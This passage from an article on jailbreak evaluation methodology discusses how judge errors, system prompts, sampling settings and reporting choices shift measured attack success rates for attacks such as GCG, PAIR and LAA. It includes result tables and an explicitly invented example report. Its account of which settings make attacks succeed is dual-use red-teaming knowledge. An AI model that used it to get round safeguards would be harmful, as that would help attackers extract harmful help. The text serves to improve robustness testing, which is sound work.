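In the earlier example of two equally vulnerable models, this correction changes the measured rates of 46% and 60% back to 50% for both. It requires the judge's true and false positive rates for each model and attack, but Chouldechova and colleagues found that jailbreak studies rarely report a judge's accuracy separately for each model. Converting between success rates for one attempt and for many attempts requires the number of successes for each request, which readers can't work out from a single published rate.

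Readers may not know which success rate a paper reports. Chouldechova and colleagues found that definitions of these rates are frequently ambiguous and that the released code often omits the calculation. "Top-1", for instance, has two meanings. In one paper, a request counts as a success if any of several prompt templates works on it. In another, Top-1 is the highest success rate achieved by any single template. If one template works only on half of the requests and a second works only on the other half, the Top-1 rate is 100% by the first definition and 50% by the second.

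Much of the missing information exists but is unpublished. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) recommends that researchers report the success rate of every attack variant they tested, the best and average rates, and the share of requests on which at least one variant succeeded. The paper notes that this takes little extra work, because anyone who reports a best case must already have the results for the other variants.

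No formula can correct for a different system prompt or chat template, so the only remedy is to rerun the test, which a laboratory can do if it has the model and the attack's code. *Jailbreak Foundry* suggests that careful reruns can remove a good part of the discrepancy. The fourth premise is therefore mostly right about a reader who has only the two papers, but too pessimistic about a team with the time and equipment to repeat the tests.

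### Whether the order of attacks and models survives

Attacks could keep the same ranking even if their success rates shift between papers, and Monteuuis and colleagues defend a version of this view. They call comparing rates between papers statistically meaningless, but the order of the attacks in their tests (PAIR, TAP, Best-of-N) stayed the same when they varied the number of required verdicts, the tested model's temperature or the seed.

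This is some evidence that rankings are more stable than rates, but it comes from what may be only ten requests. It also does not cover GCG or changes to the system prompt. Monteuuis and colleagues do not claim that the ranking stays the same when the judge's temperature changes. Raising that temperature lowered success rates by 15 to 54 points, so an attack could fall behind one it had led by almost 39 points.

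In other studies, the ranking of attacks did change. Nguyen and colleagues reversed the ranking of two attacks, one built on fictional scenarios and one on rewriting the request, by changing the number and arrangement of attempts. Feng and colleagues found that random changes to the text overtook a specially trained attack by the 15th attempt. Park and colleagues' results on Llama 2 7B show that a system prompt can also change the ranking.

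| System prompt | AutoDAN | PAIR | LAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 16% | 4% | 2% |
| Agreeableness | 18% | 0% | 10% |
| Neuroticism | 18% | 0% | 44% |
| Conscientiousness | 16% | 2% | 58% |

LAA has the lowest success rate with no added prompt and the highest with two of the personality prompts. A single request accounts for the difference between 2% and 4%, but LAA's rise past AutoDAN is far too large to come from so few requests.

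Rankings of models by attack success are no more reliable. With no added prompt, LAA succeeds more often on Llama 2 13B than on Llama 2 7B, but it succeeds less often on the 13B model with 13 of the 15 everyday role prompts. Success rates on Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 are nearly equal by default but differ by 42 percentage points with the extraversion prompt.

Some rankings hold across system prompts. Under LAA, both Llama 2 models had lower success rates than the other five models with each of the six system prompts in the main tests. Llama 2 7B therefore resisted this attack better than Llama 3.1 with any of these prompts, as long as both models had the same one.

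A ranking of models assembled from separate papers can be wrong, even if the order stays the same under every change that applies to all models at once. If one paper tested Llama 2 7B with the conscientiousness prompt and another tested Llama 3.1 with the extraversion prompt, the success rates would be 58% and 38%, and Llama 2 7B would look less safe. Yet it is the safer model under either prompt (58% against 86% with conscientiousness, and 16% against 38% with extraversion). Monteuuis and colleagues likewise consider comparisons invalid if they mix different numbers of verdicts.

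### Large effects and flawed measurements

Beyer and colleagues, who are among the strongest critics of current practice, also give a reason to tolerate its flaws. A small test takes few resources and can show that a method is useful if the effect is large enough. Their example is the LAA paper, which needed only about 50 requests to show that attacks adapted to a particular model can reach very high success rates.

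The experiment by Wan and colleagues supports this. They collected responses from Llama 2 7B Chat and Llama 3 8B under two attacks and gave the same responses to eight automatic judges. One attack was GCG, and the other used Arditi and colleagues' method to suppress refusals inside the model. All eight judges scored the second attack far higher, although its lead ranged from 58 to 91 points depending on the judge and model.

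The judges were less reliable on the small difference between the two models under GCG.

| Judge | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench's classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 3.5% | 7.7% |

A paper could conclude that Llama 3 is safer if it used HarmBench's classifier, or less safe if it used OpenAI's tool. Labels from one human annotator show no clear difference. HarmBench's classifier missed 16 of the 26 successes that the annotator found on Llama 3, mostly fake news and fake reviews. OpenAI's tool, which checks only the response, flagged many refusals because they mentioned bombs or weapons.

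Beyer and colleagues also point out that machine learning has advanced despite flawed measurements. In image recognition, improvements developed on one dataset often carried over to others. Image generation improved quickly even though its usual metrics were biased and often disagreed with human perception. This progress suggests that noisy comparisons are not a fundamental barrier.

The same paper describes a less encouraging precedent from image classification. Researchers have tried for about a decade to protect classifiers from inputs designed to fool them, and the problem remains largely unsolved. Beyer and colleagues partly blame faulty evaluations, which made it hard to see which defences worked. Many defences that had looked strong were broken soon after their release. Jailbreak research is closer to this case than to image generation, because it too has to measure how well a system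 withstands an opponent who adapts.

The field can progress even if published rates are not comparable, because researchers can rerun older attacks alongside their own instead of relying on the numbers in earlier papers.

### What two papers can still establish

One harmful response is enough to prove that an attack can work, provided that someone has read it and confirmed that it gives real help. This check is necessary because even a high success rate can include many false positives, as with the translation attack. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt red teaming used to show that an attack can work from their criticism, because it produces examples rather than measurements.

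Differences in setup between papers can strengthen the evidence that an attack works. If two teams confirm successes with different system prompts, templates and temperatures, the attack does not depend on one unusual setup. A low success rate is not equally good evidence that a model is safe. LAA's 2% on Llama 2 7B would have looked like strong resistance to anyone who had not tried another system prompt.

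Results from two separate papers normally can't establish that one attack or model is ten points better than another. That conclusion requires both papers to measure the same quantity, use judges that are about equally accurate, and include several hundred requests in each test. Without that information, even a very large gap between papers is weak evidence, as the rates of 91% and 4.2% for GCG show. A large gap within one paper is stronger evidence if both attacks were tested on the same model with the same requests and counting rule.

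## Which settings should a robustness test use?

Researchers have used or proposed four ways to choose settings: one fixed standard, the settings of real deployments, the worst case an attacker can reach, and a spread of ordinary settings. The table applies each to Park and colleagues' results for the LAA attack on Llama 2 7B.

| Approach | Settings | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed standard | Temperature 0, no added system prompt | 2% |
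| Deployment | Temperature 1, no added system prompt | 20% |
| Worst case | Temperature 0, the worst of six system prompt conditions | 58% |
| Spread | Temperature 0, all six conditions | Mean 24%, standard deviation 20 points |

The model and the attack are the same in every row, so a tester has to decide which figure is relevant to their question.

### One fixed standard

HarmBench uses greedy decoding and a limit of 512 tokens per response for every model. Mazeika and colleagues chose greedy decoding because it requires only one response per test prompt, which made it practical to compare 18 attacks on 33 models and defences. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) is a similar benchmark with 100 harmful requests and a public leaderboard. It also uses greedy decoding (temperature 0), but stops each response after 150 tokens by default. It includes the system prompts,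 the judge's instructions, and an archive of attack prompts and responses, so others can add results without rerunning earlier tests.

The choice between the two standards can change the measured result. A 150-token limit allows about 100 English words. JailbreakBench's judge counts a success only if the response gives specific harmful details, so an answer with a long introduction could fail at 150 tokens and succeed at 512.

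A standard can also keep an outdated setting in use. JailbreakBench tests Llama 2 with Meta's original safety instructions, which Meta had stopped recommending the year before the benchmark's release. In the benchmark's check on 100 harmless requests, Llama 2 refused more than 60%, while Vicuna refused 9%.

Using the same settings doesn't make attacks equal either. Chao and colleagues chose not to standardise attack programs in JailbreakBench because attacks may have to adapt to each defence. Their version of LAA succeeded on 90% of requests to Llama 2 7B, even with the safety instructions in place. Park and colleagues measured 2% for LAA on the same model without those instructions. Both tests used temperature 0. The JailbreakBench version started from a manually improved prompt and a precomputed text, which may explain much of the gap, though the requests and judges also differed.

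Commercial models can change even under a fixed testing standard. After Chao and colleagues released their attack prompts, GCG's success rate on OpenAI's GPT models fell to about 5%, probably because of safety patches. The leaderboard therefore records the date of each test. It also records whether the model ran locally or on a cloud service, which changed success rates by at most 1 to 3 percentage points.

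The main weakness of both standards is that few people use a chatbot with greedy decoding. A model with a low rate under either standard may still occasionally give harmful responses.

### The settings of real deployment

Beyer and colleagues recommend sampling several responses under realistic conditions and judging each one separately. They add that greedy decoding can favour attack prompts that work only under that setting.

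Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, show how to turn such samples into a guarantee. If S of n responses to a request are harmful, the chance that the next one is harmful is at most

B(1 − δ; S + 1, n − S)

with a probability of at least 1 − δ. B is the quantile of a beta distribution with the two shape parameters after the semicolon. If none of the responses is harmful, the bound simplifies to 1 − δ^(1/n). The table gives its value for 95% confidence.

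| Responses, none harmful | Upper bound on the chance of harm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,024 | 0.29% |

One sampled refusal is therefore weak evidence that a model refuses reliably. For judges that give graded scores, Scholten and colleagues calculate an upper bound on the chance that a response exceeds any given score. The bound is the measured share of responses above that score plus √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), which adds 3.8 points with 1,024 responses. It is looser than the 0.29% bound because it holds for every score threshold at once.

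Scholten and colleagues drew 1,024 responses per JailbreakBench request from three small models and report that greedy decoding consistently understated the risk. But their plots of average harmfulness show only one request per model, and Chouldechova and colleagues found almost no change in the average across 100 requests on Llama 2 13B Chat. The case for sampling is therefore stronger when a test measures rare harmful responses than when it measures the average.

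*Leak@k* (2025), a study of whether models forget information that developers try to remove, makes the related criticism that the earlier method measures the risk per response and not how that risk grows over repeated attempts. A tester can partly fix this by inserting the bound b on the risk per response into 1 − (1 − b)^K, where K is the number of attempts. With a bound of 0.29%, the chance of at least one harmful response in 1,000 attempts could still be as high as 95%.

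Testing 100 requests this way takes 102,400 responses instead of 100. The guarantee also holds only if the judge makes no errors. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, no number of samples will push the bound much below 1%. Scholten and colleagues add that the guarantee covers only the exact inputs tested, while an attacker can reword a request.

The same model can also be deployed in many configurations. It may run with one system prompt in a tutoring service and another in a customer service tool, and the operator can change either prompt at any time.

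### The worst case

The worst-case success rate is the maximum of ASR(φ) over all φ in Φ, where Φ is the set of settings that an attacker can reach. This is the natural measure for security, because an attacker who can choose the settings will choose favourable ones.

Nobody can test every setting, so the measured worst case is only the worst that the tester tried. Beyer and colleagues acknowledge that most research, including their own, doesn't aim for true worst-case robustness, which would require a model never to give a harmful response to any input. They look for jailbreaks that people could use in practice and find in reasonable time. Chao and colleagues narrow the range further by not letting attackers change the system prompt or supply the beginning of the model's reply, so their leaderboard may understate the risk from someone who can do either.

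Chance also tends to make the highest measured success rate too high. Suppose every request has a 50% chance of success under each of six settings, and a tester sends 50 requests under each. The highest of the six measured rates will average about 59%. A tester can avoid this bias by finding the worst setting with one group of requests and measuring its success rate with another. HarmBench already has a suitable split, with 100 behaviours for tuning and 410 for testing.

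A worst-case search also needs a judge that counts only useful answers as successes. Otherwise, the search may pick a temperature so high that the model produces nonsense.

### A spread of ordinary settings

Park and colleagues recommend reporting both the success rate and how much it varies across ordinary system prompts. Reporting the variation reveals differences that testing a single configuration would miss, such as the one between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 under LAA.

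The result depends heavily on which prompts the tester includes. For Llama 2 7B, the sensitivity indicator is 0.60 with all five personality prompts. With only the openness, extraversion and agreeableness prompts, it would rise to 0.89, and the model would look about as stable as Llama 3. The mean success rate would fall from 24% to 10.5%.

Park and colleagues call the choice of representative conditions an open question and do not present the five personality traits as a standard set. Their tests also leave out other context that can influence a model, including earlier conversation turns, personalisation and tool use. A company with many customers could make the choice less arbitrary by testing with a random sample of its customers' system prompts.

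### Who controls each setting

The best settings for a robustness test depend on what the attacker can change. Someone who runs a model from its weights can change every setting, a developer who builds an application on a commercial model can change some, and a chatbot user can change almost none. The developer column describes Anthropic's API for its Claude models.

| Setting | Chatbot user | Application developer | Person with the weights |
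|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | No, though some services accept personal instructions | Yes | Yes |
| Temperature, top-k, top-p | No | Only on some models | Yes |
| Output limit | No | Yes, up to the model's maximum | Yes |
| Amount of reasoning | Depends on the service | Partly | Yes |
| Chat template and precision | No | No | Yes |
| Number of attempts | Yes, within the service's limits | Yes, within the service's limits | Yes |

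Developers have less control over sampling than they used to. According to the AWS documentation page *Request and Response*, they can set either temperature or top-p on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, but not both. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) indicate that Claude Sonnet 4.6 still accepts non-default sampling values. However, any non-default temperature, top-p or top-k value causes an error on Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, according to an earlier edition of the notes. On Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026, setting any of these parameters can cause an error, as can supplying the beginning of the reply.

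Claude Opus 4.8 can only be sampled at the provider's default sampling settings, so a tester can't use the greedy decoding of HarmBench or JailbreakBench and has to draw enough responses to measure the variation. An attacker who uses the same interface can't change the temperature either, so a worst-case test for that attacker doesn't need to vary it.

Testers can still vary other settings, including the system prompt and the maximum number of tokens, which are both listed in Anthropic's *Create a Message*, the reference page for requests to the models. Reasoning counts towards that maximum. According to the release notes, Claude Haiku 5.5 divides the same text into more tokens than Claude Haiku 4.5 does, so a given limit allows less text on the newer model.

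Defaults can also change between model versions. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, developers can no longer turn reasoning off on this model, but they can choose an effort level. The default is medium, whereas Claude Opus 5 defaulted to high. Comparing the two models "at default settings" would therefore also compare two effort levels.

The same page describes safety classifiers that can decline a request, and an optional feature that automatically retries a declined request on another model. A jailbreak test through this interface measures the model and its classifiers together. If the retry feature is on, the judge may score another model's answer. Monteuuis and colleagues point out more generally that companies rarely disclose how such safety layers work, which makes it hard to isolate the model's own behaviour.

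These differences in control suggest different tests:

- A chatbot operator should use the service's real system prompt and sampling, let the attack adapt to them, and count success over a realistic number of attempts.
- A company that sells access to a model doesn't write its customers' system prompts. It needs a spread of ordinary prompts to estimate the risk in typical applications, and a worst-case search to cover customers who write prompts with bad intentions.
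- A developer that publishes weights should test the worst case over all settings, because anyone can delete the default system prompt or change the template.
- Researchers who want to compare a new attack with older ones can use a fixed standard, as long as they don't present the result as the risk in deployment.

### What a paper should report

Whatever settings a tester chooses, readers need to know them. Researchers disagree about which ones matter most, largely because they varied different things.

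| Study | What it varied | What it wants papers to report or standardise |
|---|---|---|
| Monteuuis and colleagues | Temperature of the tested model and the judge, number of verdicts, seed | Judge's temperature, number of verdicts in the search and the final test, confidence intervals |
| Beyer and colleagues | Chat template, token filter, precision, system message | Chat template, tokenization, quantization |
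| Park and colleagues | System prompt | Success rate and its variation across system prompts |
| Mazeika and colleagues | Number of generated tokens | One output length for all models |

Monteuuis and colleagues call the tested model's temperature and the attack's seed "secondary" and write that leaving them out rarely invalidates qualitative comparisons. But they ranked only the parameters in their own experiments, and they state that their framework does not address system prompts, tokenization or hardware. The absence of those three items from their checklist is therefore not evidence that those items matter less.

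The choice of attack also contributed to the disagreement. Monteuuis and colleagues used four black-box attacks, which send ordinary text and rely heavily on a judge during the search, so an inconsistent judge can affect both the attack and the final score. They did not test GCG, which is sensitive to exact tokens. Beyer and colleagues used GCG in their experiment on implementation details, but did not vary the temperature in that experiment.

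The lists are therefore complementary, and researchers can follow all of them with little extra work. Some items make others unnecessary. For example, the number of verdicts per response hardly matters when the judge runs at temperature 0.

For the test as a whole, Beyer and colleagues also recommend that papers separate attacks that try one finished prompt from those that keep trying until something works, and compare attacks at equal effort or equal success. They say papers should use more than one judge and check a sample of verdicts by hand, and that about 100 examples would be enough. Because voluntary advice is easy to ignore, they want conferences to make such rules mandatory and reviewers to enforce them.

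Monteuuis and colleagues write that their frameworks will support new security benchmarks from the industry consortium MLCommons. If MLCommons adopted their minimum checklist unchanged, testers could comply without reporting the system prompt or the tested model's temperature.

### An example of a complete report

Suppose a company wants to offer a homework tutor built on an open-weight model. Its main concern is users who can only type messages into the chat window. All details and results in the table are invented.

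| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | How often can a user of the tutor get harmful help? |
| Attacker's control | User messages only, as ordinary text without special tokens |
| Model | Tutor-8B, release of 2 November 2026, 16-bit weights |
| Software and hardware | SGLang with fixed-order kernels, exact version in the archive; one A100 graphics card |
| Chat template | The developer's own file, unchanged, with a copy in the archive |
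| System prompt | "You are a patient homework tutor for secondary schools." |
| Sampling | Temperature 0.7, top-p 0.9, no top-k limit, seeds 1 to 20 |
| Output | Limit of 4,096 tokens, which 0.3% of responses reached; no separate reasoning |
| Other safeguards | None |
| Requests | All 300 HarmBench text requests outside the copyright category |
| Attack | PAIR, up to 60 trial responses per request, with the tutor's system prompt and sampling |
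| Search rule | Stop after one harmful verdict from a separate search judge; otherwise keep the last prompt |
| Final test | 20 new responses to each finished prompt |
| Judge | JailbreakBench's Llama 3 70B judge and instructions, temperature 0, one verdict on each complete response |
| Single-attempt success rate | 12.0% (720 of 6,000 responses), 95% interval 9.2% to 14.8% |
| At-least-one success rate, 20 responses | 30% (90 of 300 requests), 95% interval 25% to 35% |
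| Same requests without an attack | 0.5% single-attempt, 3% at least once in 20 |
| Ten other tutoring prompts, finished attacks replayed | Mean 13%, standard deviation 4 points, range 7% to 21% |
| Check by hand | 93 of 100 flagged responses were harmful, as was 1 of 100 unflagged responses |
| Archive | All prompts, responses and verdicts, with restricted access |

The hand check is essential because, in Chao and colleagues' validation, this judge wrongly flagged 11.6% of the responses that people considered harmless. At that rate, false positives alone could produce a measured success rate of about 12%. The hand check suggests that the judge did much better on the tutor's responses. If 93% of flagged responses and 1% of the others are harmful, the real rate is 0.93 × 12% + 0.01 × 88%, also about 12%.

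The interval for the single-attempt rate treats the 300 requests, not the 6,000 responses, as the independent observations.

If the company also published the tutor's weights, this report would no longer cover the main risk. The report would need further tests without the system prompt, with other templates and sampling settings, and with attacks that use the weights.
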